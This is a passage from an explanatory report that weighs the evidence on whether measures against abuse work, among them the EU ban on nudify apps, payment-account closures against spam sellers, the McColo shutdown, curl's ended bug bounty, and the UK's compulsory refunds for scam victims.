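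On the first day, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most visited nudify websites in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have closed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites mostly rely on users ticking a box to say they have consent. The test couldn't establish that the sites would break the law, because the person pictured wasn't real, but the sites had no evident way to tell whether someone in a photograph had agreed.

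One day is too short a time to judge the ban, and enforcement was only beginning. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and Austria had not yet named its authority, according to the country's Green party, Grüne (2026). The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about what they do to keep nudify apps off their services. These companies have offices and revenue in Europe, so they have more reason to comply than an anonymous operator abroad.

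Open-weight models will be harder to restrict. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis tested sent photographs to a model that the sites labelled as Alibaba's Qwen. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the ban to cover the misuse of such models, along with "gateway" sites that link to a nudify app beside a named person's biography or photograph. It found 22 members of the European Parliament on gateway sites. It also proposes legal duties for payment companies and hosts, which would add a demand-side measure to the ban.

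As a baseline, the ten leading sites had 38 million visits in October 2026, of which about 6.3 million (17%) came from the EU. If EU visits fall while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably having an effect. However, some of the fall could be due to people in the EU starting to use VPNs to hide their location. A rise in visits to smaller sites would also weaken the evidence that the ban is working.

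### The American removal law

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 is mainly a demand-side measure. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In the terms used for scams, the removal duty is a delivery control. It should most affect people who want to humiliate someone publicly, and hardly affect those who keep the images to themselves.

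Removal also deals with images made before the tool was restricted. On 15 January 2026, after both of X's restrictions, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The 48-hour rule was not yet in force. Even under that rule, someone has to find and report the image, and a copy can spread widely in two days. Shultz and colleagues note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal.

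## Does spam fall when the money stops?

Closing merchants' card accounts shut down many sellers of spam-advertised counterfeit software in late 2011, but most online pharmacies found another bank. In late 2008, the disconnection of McColo, a company that hosted spammers' servers, cut the world's spam by more than half, but the effect lasted only four months. The only recent case with before-and-after numbers is the program curl, which stopped paying cash rewards for reports of security flaws. Junk reports stopped soon afterwards, but better AI is a more likely reason than the end of the rewards.

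### What a spam email earns

Product spam advertises goods such as pills, replica watches or copied software. The buyer usually pays by card and receives the order, so the seller depends on the same payment system as an honest shop.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often pharmacy spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely), and changed the links in some of the spam it was sending so that they led to a copy of the spammers' pharmacy. The copy took no card details and counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page. Almost 350 million emails over 26 days produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million emails, which would have brought in $2,731.88.

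The campaign brought in about $7.80 per million emails. Sellers typically paid spammers a 40–50% commission, which would leave a spammer with less than $4 per million. Hiring someone to send spam cost just under $80 per million, so anyone paying that price would have lost most of their money. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the Storm botnet's owners were sending spam for themselves at a much lower cost. They estimated that the whole botnet's pharmacy spam could bring in $3.5 million a year, but warned against applying this one campaign's conversion rate to other spam.

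Under the profit model, either approach could work when margins are this thin. Suppose a spammer earns $3.90 per million emails and spends $2 on sending them. Doubling the cost or halving the income would make the spam unprofitable. The success of a measure then depends on how quickly the spammer can replace what it takes away.

The sellers were much larger businesses than these conversion rates suggest. Kanich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *Show Me the Money*, noticed that the shops numbered their orders in sequence. They bought from a shop twice and subtracted the first order number from the second to count the orders in between. Seven pharmacies together received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three software shops more than 37,000. These are upper limits, because they include orders that failed at payment. Even so, a single business could take in well over $1 million a month.

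### Following the money to three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the bottleneck in this trade. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and grouped those selling drugs, replicas and software into 45 sales programmes. A sales programme runs the shop, takes the payment, ships the goods, and pays independent spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

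The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with Visa cards, and 76 went through. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which named the bank that had collected the money for each seller. Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Latvia, handled payments for the programmes advertised in over 95% of the spam. This figure assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

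Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains, for example. But domains were far easier for spammers to replace than banks.

| What the seller needs | Share handled by the largest supplier | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | A few dollars at most, within minutes |
| Web hosting | Over 10% | From $30 a month, or less on infected computers |
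| Bank account for card payments | Over 60% | Several days to weeks, plus the loss of withheld revenue |

Withheld revenue is a large part of the cost. A card customer can dispute a payment months later, and if the seller has vanished, the seller's bank has to cover the refund. Banks that accept risky merchants therefore commonly withhold 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller taking $1 million a month could have $600,000 withheld, and may lose all of it if the bank closes the account over a complaint.

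Few banks wanted such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but only one new bank appeared.

### Closing the accounts

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011 and raised fines for banks that served sellers of counterfeit goods. Under a new complaints process, a company whose brand was being copied could buy from a suspect site and send the evidence to the card network, which would trace the seller's bank and tell it to act or face a fine.

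McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured this effect in *Priceless*. They followed 40 sales programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software, for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. They also obtained records, starting in November 2011, of roughly 170 complaints against the merchant accounts of more than 25 programmes.

The complaints nearly always closed the account, usually within 30 days, but a seller could stay in business by opening another. PharmCash, a mid-sized pharmacy programme, lost accounts in Mauritius and Georgia and opened new ones at the same two banks. After a second round of complaints, it moved to two banks in China.

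The table gives the result of the researchers' next purchases after an account fell out of use.

| After an account stopped working | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Seller used a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
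| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

For pharmacies, complaints mainly forced a change of bank and didn't raise the share of accounts after which purchases failed for good. For software, that share doubled to 38%, but this was only six accounts. The figure may also understate the damage, because a seller that moved between three banks before giving up would count as two moves and one closure.

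The sellers' messages are better evidence that the software trade collapsed. In late November 2011, the programme OEMPay told its spammers to stop sending customers because its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-speaking forum soon reported that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed". ("OEM" was the trade's name for this software.) This was exaggerated, because at least two programmes kept their accounts. A Latvian bank that had served several programmes was also caught up in a banking crisis that month, which must have added to the disruption but doesn't explain why sellers had so much trouble finding other banks.

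McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between the two trades mainly to how persistently companies complained. One large software company complained about every programme selling its products, and complained again whenever a programme opened a new account. A bank that took on one of these programmes could expect trouble almost immediately. The drug companies' complaints covered less of the drug trade, which was also larger, more profitable and better organised.

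The study measured whether sellers could take payments, not how much spam people received. OEMPay's message shows how blocking payments could reduce spam, since a spammer has no reason to advertise a shop that can't pay commission. But software made up only about 2% of the spam that Levchenko and colleagues had tracked for the three types of product, while drugs made up 93%. Few people would have noticed a difference in their inbox even if every software seller had closed for good.

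### How the merchants fought back

Complaints relied on test purchases, so sellers tried to identify the test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence, a card statement or a prescription. Some blocked cards from particular issuers, and some accepted only existing customers.

These checks also put off real buyers. One spammer complained that new customers cancelled as soon as they learned they had to send photo identification, and another said only about 10% of orders were going through. A seller who served only existing customers could lose a lot of revenue, although repeat orders could make up 30% of sales. In the profit model, sellers accepted a lower conversion rate to protect the share they kept.

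Other tactics exploited the rules. Only the owner of a copied brand could complain, so two software programmes removed that company's products and kept selling everyone else's. Pharmacies began offering sildenafil in place of Viagra, although some customers may not have known they are the same drug.

Sellers also disguised what they were selling. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacies' payments had the right code. By mid-2012, about 70% were labelled as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software programme ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Sellers could easily lose these accounts, because many banks close them as soon as they learn of the mislabelling, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

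The study ended in the summer of 2012, less than a year after the campaign against software sellers began. It can't show whether the trade recovered once the complaints stopped, or whether the pharmacies' disguises kept working.

### What cryptocurrency changes

Sellers who lost their card accounts tried PayPal, Western Union, cash on delivery and Bitcoin. By all accounts, the software sellers' attempts with PayPal and Bitcoin failed. Cards had brought in over 95% of revenue at one large pharmacy, and few shoppers in 2012 knew how to pay for spam-advertised goods any other way.

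Cryptocurrency has none of the features that made banks a bottleneck. The seller doesn't need a bank's approval, the customer can't dispute the payment, and nobody withholds 10% of the seller's revenue for six months. Many more people can now use cryptocurrency, as the losses to cryptocurrency investment scams show.

The same method could still work against product spam today. An investment scammer can spend weeks teaching a victim to buy cryptocurrency, and the promised profits give the victim a reason to learn. Someone buying a $100 packet of pills may leave at the first unfamiliar step, as customers did when pharmacies asked for identification. Closing card accounts should therefore still hurt sellers who depend on quick purchases by strangers, but do much less to scams that build a relationship first. This is an inference from how the two trades work, and sales data from shops that switched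 from cards to cryptocurrency would test it.

### Taking away the spammers' servers

The closest equivalent to a supply-side measure in the history of spam is an attack on the equipment that sends it. In November 2008, its internet providers disconnected McColo, which hosted the control servers of botnets that sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009).

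Spam fell overnight. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, saw attempts to deliver spam drop by about 60%. Other reports of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, probably in part because some companies counted only messages that had got past a blocklist.

The fall in spam attempts after McColo was disconnected overstates what people noticed, because McColo's customers had been sending a lot of the spam that was easiest to stop. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) describes the effect at one internet provider. The number of emails the provider discarded because the addresses didn't exist fell from up to 900,000 a day to about 50,000. Spam from blacklisted senders also fell by more than spam overall. The spam that remained was harder to filter.

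The McColo shutdown left the computers infected, and they needed only new instructions to send spam again. When McColo briefly got back online through another network, Spamhaus saw the bots start sending spam within hours. That connection was soon cut too, but spam began to rise after two weeks and regained its old level in four months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that spam volume recovered fully, even though it had fallen in 87% of the regions that sent spam.

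If spam stayed 60% lower for two weeks and then rose steadily for the rest of the four months, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam. That is a lot for a few companies to achieve by dropping one customer. Unlike the software complaints, the disconnection also affected all kinds of spam at once.

The two cases don't prove that attacking payments lasts longer than attacking equipment. The software company pursued sellers from bank to bank, whereas the action against McColo happened only once. If someone had kept disconnecting the botnets' new hosts, spam might have stayed low for longer. But spammers could choose from thousands of hosting companies but only a few willing banks, so the same persistence should achieve more against payments.

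### Ending curl's bug bounty

People can also send machine-made spam to get a reward from the recipient. curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations. From 2019, its developers ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. In 2025, they received a flood of AI-written reports, known as "slop", describing nonexistent functions and crashes that had never happened.

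AI can produce bug reports so cheaply that submitting them for rewards can be profitable even if almost all are rejected. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, cites an example from the company Contrast Security in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents each. Reviewing them cost $128,000, or about $36 each. At 9 cents per report, a $500 reward would cover the sender's costs if one report in 5,600 were accepted.

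Stenberg first tried to control the reports while keeping the bounty, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. He then ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, as announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

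The figures below come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), except the fall below 5%, which appears in a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

| Period | Cash reward | Number of reports | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than twice the earlier rate | Fell below 5% |
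| March–April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The junk problem ended, but the number of reports doubled. For every 100 reports that arrived in 2025, 200 arrived in the same length of time by spring 2026. The number describing a real security flaw rose from at most five to about 31. The other 169 included many ordinary bugs worth fixing, so the number of worthless reports may well have fallen. But if money had been the main reason for sending reports, the total should have dropped. Many people evidently had other motives, such as public credit, promoting a security business or wanting to help.

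Better AI explains both changes more easily. A model that finds real flaws produces fewer false reports and gives more people a reason to report what they find. When Stenberg asked other software projects, more than two dozen reported the same trend, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, and they can't all have ended a bounty in the same month. His poll was informal, though, and he didn't report which of these projects offered rewards.

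curl also changed how it received reports. It left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the bounty, for GitHub in February and went back in March. That makes three changes within about two months, counting the improvement in AI. Comparing junk reports at projects that kept their bounties with those at similar projects that ended them would help to separate the effect of the money. If the junk vanished from both groups at the same time, the bounty made little difference.

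Removing the reward did not reduce curl's workload. The project closed its reporting form for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, recorded about ten reports a day during one stretch in October, although curl's disclosure policy still ruled out any reward. According to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. Stenberg notes in his slides that a good report takes longer to check than a bad one, sometimes days.

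The developers have since limited what people can send them privately. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that from 26 October people would have to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of recent submissions concerned such flaws. A separate rule allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. This kind of limit works whatever the sender's motive, because it restricts how much one account can send rather than how much the sender can earn.

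### Royalties and advertising income

Music services such as Deezer and Spotify, and platforms such as YouTube and Meta, pay some of the people who upload songs, videos and posts. If someone uploads AI-made material in bulk for this income, it is easier to cut off than a spam merchant's, because the platform holds the money and can withhold it without asking a bank or card network to act.

Low production costs limit what withholding royalties can achieve. Suppose that making and uploading a song costs 1 cent, and that the platform detects 95% of AI-made songs and withholds their royalties. Uploading remains profitable if a song that escapes detection earns more than 20 cents on average. At a detection rate of 99%, it would have to earn more than $1. The last few percentage points of detection therefore matter a great deal, but honest musicians will lose income if raising the rate also means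 wrongly flagging more of their songs.

A fall in payments to AI-made songs would show only that the platform had stopped paying. Showing that the policy had reduced spam would also require new uploads to fall, and by more than on services that still paid. Uploads might keep rising regardless, because many people make AI songs for fun or to attract an audience, and they lose nothing when royalties are withheld.

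## Do scams fall when banks must pay for them?

In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams. Over the next year, the value of these scams on the country's main bank-transfer system was about 21% lower than in 2023, and the rule probably caused part of the fall. The banking industry's totals, which count a scam only when a bank closes the claim, rose by 19% in 2025. Slow reporting of investment scams explains much but not all of this rise, and some scammers seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover.

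### Why victims used to bear the loss

When a thief uses a stolen card or password, a UK bank generally has to refund the customer, because the customer never agreed to the payment. In an authorised push payment scam, the customer makes the transfer, so the bank could argue that it had only followed instructions. The bank that received the money usually paid nothing, even though it had provided the account the scammer used.

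Many large banks joined a voluntary refund code, which covered about 90% of relevant transactions by 2022, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a report the regulator commissioned. In 2023, members repaid 68% of their customers' scam losses, while firms outside the code repaid 17%, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee.

### How the UK rule works

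The Payment Systems Regulator wrote the new rule for Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers. The Bank of England wrote a similar one for CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. Both apply to other payment firms as well as banks. A claim goes through four steps:

1. The victim reports the scam to their own bank within 13 months of the payment.
2. The bank decides whether the rule covers the payment and whether the victim took enough care.
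3. If the claim qualifies, the bank normally refunds the victim within five business days. It can hold back up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000.
4. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.

If someone loses £6,000 and their bank doesn't hold back the £100, each bank therefore pays £3,000.

A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was careless, for example by ignoring a relevant warning or failing to report the scam promptly. It can't do this, or hold back the £100, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. More than 99% of qualifying claims are below the £85,000 cap.

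The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes with a genuine seller over the quality or delivery of goods. It also excludes transfers between a person's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the second account. These gaps matter for cryptocurrency investment scams, because victims often begin by sending money to an exchange.

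### Why refunds might prevent scams

A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, but the scammer keeps the money. In the profit model, the share that scammers keep falls only when a bank blocks the payment or recovers it. Banks rarely recover much. Since the rule began, sending banks have recovered 16% of the value of qualifying claims. The rule can therefore reduce scams only by giving banks a reason to stop more payments.

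Suppose a detection system costs £1 million a year and would prevent £3 million of scams. A bank that refunded 17% of losses would save £510,000, so the system wouldn't pay for itself. If the bank must refund everything but recovers half from the receiving bank, it saves £1.5 million. The receiving bank, which used to pay nothing, now also saves £1.5 million for every £3 million of scams it keeps out of its accounts.

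The change was smaller for members of the voluntary code. A bank that already refunded 68% of losses by itself would have saved about £2 million from the same system, more than it saves now that another bank pays half. Its main new incentive is to find mule accounts held by its own customers.

Firms' accounts to Frontier Economics largely fit this reasoning. Firms outside the code more often described major new investment, while members described improvements to systems they already had. One firm outside the code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in a programme of machine-learning models, payment holds and clearer warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, although a firm's own forecast is a weak benchmark. A member of the code said it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at that time without the rule.

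### How much do victims get back?

Repayment has improved, but published rates differ because they are based on different totals. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million between October 2024 and March 2026, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims. This rate excludes claims that banks judged to be outside the rule. Of about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, 301,500 qualified.

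Frontier Economics measured refunds as a share of all confirmed scam losses on Faster Payments, including many that the rule does not cover. That share rose from 54% to 65%. It still ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they record claims differently and some refuse more of them.

### Did scams fall?

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, has the longest data series. The figures for early 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports on the association's half-year data.

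| Period | Cases | Losses | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154,614 | £421 million | 42% |
| 2021 | 195,996 | £583 million | 44% |
| 2022 | 207,372 | £485 million | 59% |
| 2023 | 232,427 | £460 million | 62% |
| 2024 | 231,474 | £484 million | 56% |
| 2025 | 248,070 | £576 million | 61% |
| January–June 2026 | 138,345 | £316 million | 65% |

These totals give no sign that the rule worked, but Frontier Economics found that losses fell when it counted each scam on the day the victim paid. It compared the year after October 2024 with April to December 2023, and included only scams reported within six months, so that recent scams had as long to be reported as older ones. After adjusting for a summer peak, it found that losses on Faster Payments were 21%, or £73 million a year, lower. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116.

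The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and rose again in spring and summer 2025. Most of that increase was in small scams, such as fake online sales.

The two sets of figures differ largely because of investment scams, which account for £63 million of the £92 million increase in UK Finance's 2025 total. Victims may believe for months that their money is growing. In 594 cases handled by the claims firm Refundee, they took up to 18 months on average to report the scam. Many of the investment scams in the 2025 total therefore probably began before the rule did.

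Delayed reporting explains losses from other scams less well. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance reported losses of £352 million in 2023, £326 million in 2024 and £355 million in 2025. Losses to purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, rose by 20% in 2025. Buyers usually notice a missing parcel fairly soon, so few of the purchase scams reported in 2025 can date from before October 2024. UK Finance also counts payments abroad and losses by larger companies, so its total can rise while scams covered by the rule fall.

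The latest increase also dates from the second half of 2025. Losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, but Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025* (2025) gives losses of £257.5 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves about £319 million for the second half. Losses then stayed level in early 2026. They are still high, and Frontier's data end in September 2025, too early to include most of the period of higher losses.

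### Did the rule cause the fall?

Losses had also fallen before refunds became compulsory. UK Finance's total for losses dropped by 21% between 2021 and 2023, as much as the fall that Frontier Economics measured later. The decline seems to have continued into 2024. In regulatory data summarised by Plenitude Consulting, losses were 18% lower and cases 13% lower in the first half of that year than a year earlier.

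Frontier treats January to September 2024 as a transition period, because the regulator had published the final rule in December 2023 and banks were preparing for it. That is reasonable, but the data would look the same if scams were already falling for other reasons.

Other measures took effect at the same time. In October 2024, more firms had to start checking payees' names, and a change in the law let banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer. Because the refund rule applied to every firm at once, Frontier had no unaffected UK banks for comparison.

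Its best evidence is the difference between firms. The five that had received the most scam money for their size reduced that rate by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least reduced theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. Similarly, the five firms with the highest rates of outgoing scams reduced them by 43–88%. The firms with the highest rates had the most to lose from compulsory refunds, so one would expect them to make the largest reductions if the rule worked.

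A firm with an exceptionally bad 2023 would probably have improved even without the rule, because unusually bad results are partly due to chance. Many of the worst firms were also new or small, with basic controls that they might have upgraded anyway. Monthly figures from before 2023 would help to test this. If firms with high and low rates had moved in parallel for years and diverged only once the rule was final, the evidence that the rule caused the improvement would be much stronger.

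Overall, the evidence makes it likely that the rule reduced the scams it covers, but the 21% fall does not measure the rule's effect. The effect could also be larger than 21% if scams would otherwise have grown.

Later data undercut some early reports of success. UK Finance's first figures for 2024, reported in Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, showed a 20% fall in cases, but the revised figures show a fall of less than 1%. On the rule's first anniversary, the Payment Systems Regulator said that claims were down because firms were stopping fraud, but its later data show that claims rose over the first 13 months. Part of that increase would have happened even if fraud had stayed constant, because only payments made after the rule began could qualify and victims needed time to discover the fraud.

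### Where did the scams go?

Payments abroad show the clearest sign of displacement. Losses from personal accounts to foreign ones were roughly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. This £39 million increase would cancel out more than half of the £73 million saved if the rule caused all of it. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed thought scammers were changing their payment methods, but nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to the rule.

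Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose too, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. These are rough estimates based on 13 firms. The growth began in 2023, well before the rule, and wider use of cryptocurrency probably explains part of it. Many of these payments are already in Frontier's main figures, so they don't all have to be subtracted from the 21% fall.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends largely on how much fraud it displaced. Firms spent an estimated £44–56 million a year more on prevention and paperwork. Subtracting that from the £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Frontier also assumed that slow-to-report scams had fallen, which adds £18 million, and that the rule caused all the growth in foreign payments, which subtracts £39 million. Together, these assumptions change the result to between a loss of £4 million and a gain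 of £8 million. This excludes the distress that victims avoid and any growth in scams that the rule prevented.

### Payee checks, warnings and holds

A payee check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. It should help most when a victim thinks they are paying someone else, such as a solicitor whose bank details a criminal has replaced. It does little when the victim has met the scammer online, believes their story and knows whose account the money is going to.

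UK losses have changed as this reasoning predicts. UK Finance groups scams that redirect a payment from its intended recipient with impersonation of banks, the police and company bosses. This group made up over half of losses in 2020 but just under a quarter in 2025. Its losses fell by at least a third, to £139 million. Losses to scams in which victims pay the person they meant to pay, but for something like a fake investment or a non-existent product, reached a record £437 million that year.

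The largest banks introduced payee checks in 2020, so the timing is also consistent with the checks having reduced scams. But those banks also improved their warnings and monitoring in the same years, and impersonation scams may have declined after the pandemic for other reasons. Smaller firms adopted the checks in 2023 and 2024. Comparing redirected payments to firms with and without the checks in those years would give a much better estimate of their effect.

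Warnings have the same weakness as payee checks. UK Finance says people who trust the payee tend to go ahead regardless. Some firms now have specialist staff talk to customers about risky payments, which they call "breaking the spell". Staff can ask questions that a warning screen can't, but these conversations are expensive relative to a £50 purchase.

Under the Banking Protocol, a long-running scheme, staff in bank branches call the police when they think a customer is being scammed. In one case, roofers had charged two vulnerable customers £16,000 and were waiting outside the bank for another £15,000 when officers arrested them. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025 from 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call. The total counts the payments that staff interrupted, so it may include money that some customers later paid the scammer by another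 route.

Payment holds give the victim time to think, or to talk to someone the scammer doesn't control. They should be most useful against scams that depend on urgency, such as a call claiming that the customer's savings are in danger. A romance scammer who has spent months on a victim can wait another day. However, romance scams involve almost ten payments on average, so a bank has several chances to notice the scam. UK firms introduced holds alongside other controls, and the evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of the holds.

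### Do refunds make customers careless?

Critics of compulsory refunds worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. A customer who expects a refund might ignore a warning or falsely claim to be a victim. Either would raise the number of claims and could hide a fall in scams.

The regulator sees no sign that customers have become much less careful, since banks reject only 2–3% of claims for lack of caution. This is weak evidence, because the rate reflects banks' policies as well as customers' behaviour. One firm rejected over 25% of claims on this ground while others rejected none, and banks told Frontier Economics that the ground is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless.

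Low awareness is a better reason to doubt that moral hazard has had much effect so far. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed, and people can't rely on a refund they haven't heard of. Even if knowing about the rule made people 20% more likely to fall for a scam, the number of victims would rise by only about 5%. The effect could grow as more people learn about the rule.

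Even with refunds, people still have reasons to be careful. A victim may lose £100, wait weeks for a decision or get nothing. In the regulator's survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects such as distress. Most victims also think the payment is genuine, so they aren't knowingly taking a risk in the hope of a refund.

Moral hazard is most plausible for small purchases, where a buyer may suspect a scam but take the chance on a cheap phone. It could explain the growth in small scams in 2025, but so could scammers asking for smaller amounts to avoid the banks' checks. The £100 deduction could help distinguish these explanations, because firms outside the old code apply it in 93% of cases and former members in 53%. If refunds encourage carelessness, scams of a few hundred pounds should have grown faster at firms that don't deduct the £100 than at otherwise similar firms that do.

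False claims appear to be rare. Banks rejected 0.2% of claims because they concluded that the customer had invented the scam. A few banks suspect that the true number of false claims has risen but lack the evidence to refuse payment.

### Singapore and Australia

Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that the UK was still the only country with compulsory refunds for authorised push payment scams. Other countries tie compensation to a company's failure to follow set rules.

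Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. It covers phishing scams in which the victim enters login details on a fake website and the scammer then takes the money. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim gets nothing. The framework excludes people who made the transfer themselves, as victims did in roughly four out of five Singaporean scam cases in 2024.

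For those people, Singapore relies more on stopping the payment. Since mid-2025, banks have had to block or hold transfers that rapidly empty a large account. Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's transactions for up to 30 days if that person refuses to believe warnings that they are being scammed.

Singapore's police recorded scam losses of S$652 million in 2023, S$1.1 billion in 2024 and S$456 million in the first half of 2025, about 13% less than in the first half of 2024. The new holds and police powers came too late to explain the fall, and the framework probably didn't cause most of it because it covers too few scams. A single cryptocurrency theft of about S$125 million also inflated the 2024 total.

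In Australia, scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's combined figures, before Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. By then, banks had begun to hold some suspicious payments and limit transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, and the government had opened the centre in 2023 to share information about scams. These figures suggest that losses can fall substantially without compulsory refunds, though they don't show which measure was responsible.

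The Australian framework requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and those that don't can be fined more than A$50 million. It is designed to cover phone companies and online platforms as well as banks. Victims can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it, with detailed codes for each industry.

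### The United States and the European Union

US law generally makes banks refund electronic payments that the customer didn't authorise, but not payments that a scammer tricked the customer into making. Many of these scam payments go through Zelle, an instant-payment service owned by large banks. A 2024 Senate investigation, cited by Satyam and colleagues, found that the three largest of these banks reimbursed scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023. Even victims of unauthorised payments got refunds only 38% of the time, down from 62% in 2019.

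American losses have risen faster than British ones. The FBI's total rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, then by 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025. UK losses to authorised push payment scams rose by 19% in 2025. The difference is poor evidence that refunds slowed the growth in UK losses, because the two totals cover different crimes, and the FBI collects its data from victims while UK Finance collects its data from banks. Some banks on the Zelle network refund more than others, so they would allow a closer comparison if they published their scam losses and refund rates every month.

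The European Union is moving part of the way towards the UK's approach. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states reached a provisional deal on the Payment Services Regulation. It would make banks refund customers who paid a scammer posing as their own bank, if they reported the scam to the police and the bank. It would also make banks liable for losses if they failed to put required fraud controls in place. The deal still needed formal adoption, and banks would then have a transition period before they had to comply.

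Under a separate law, banks in the euro area have had to offer payee-name checks since October 2025. The Payments Association (2026), a trade body, cites a report in which European regulators put fraudulent bank transfers at €2.5 billion. If the refund duty prevents scams, losses to bank impersonation should fall after it takes effect. Losses to fake investments should change much less, because the duty mostly leaves them out.

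## Do scams fall when platforms, phone networks and launderers are targeted?

Identity checks on advertisers reduced scam advertising in Taiwan and Singapore, but Meta's systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead. Singapore, which acted on platforms, text messages and bank transfers within a few years, recorded 28% fewer scams in 2025, though no single measure clearly explains the fall. When the largest known marketplace for laundering scam money closed, much of its trade moved to a rival within weeks. AI decoys have persuaded hundreds of scammers to reveal the accounts they use, but nobody has measured how much fraud this prevented.

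### What scam advertising earns a platform

Banks that have to refund victims lose money when scams succeed, but platforms make money from the advertisements they sell to scammers unless a regulator or court makes them pay. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the news agency's 2025 reporting, describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, weighed that income. In late 2024, Meta staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion.

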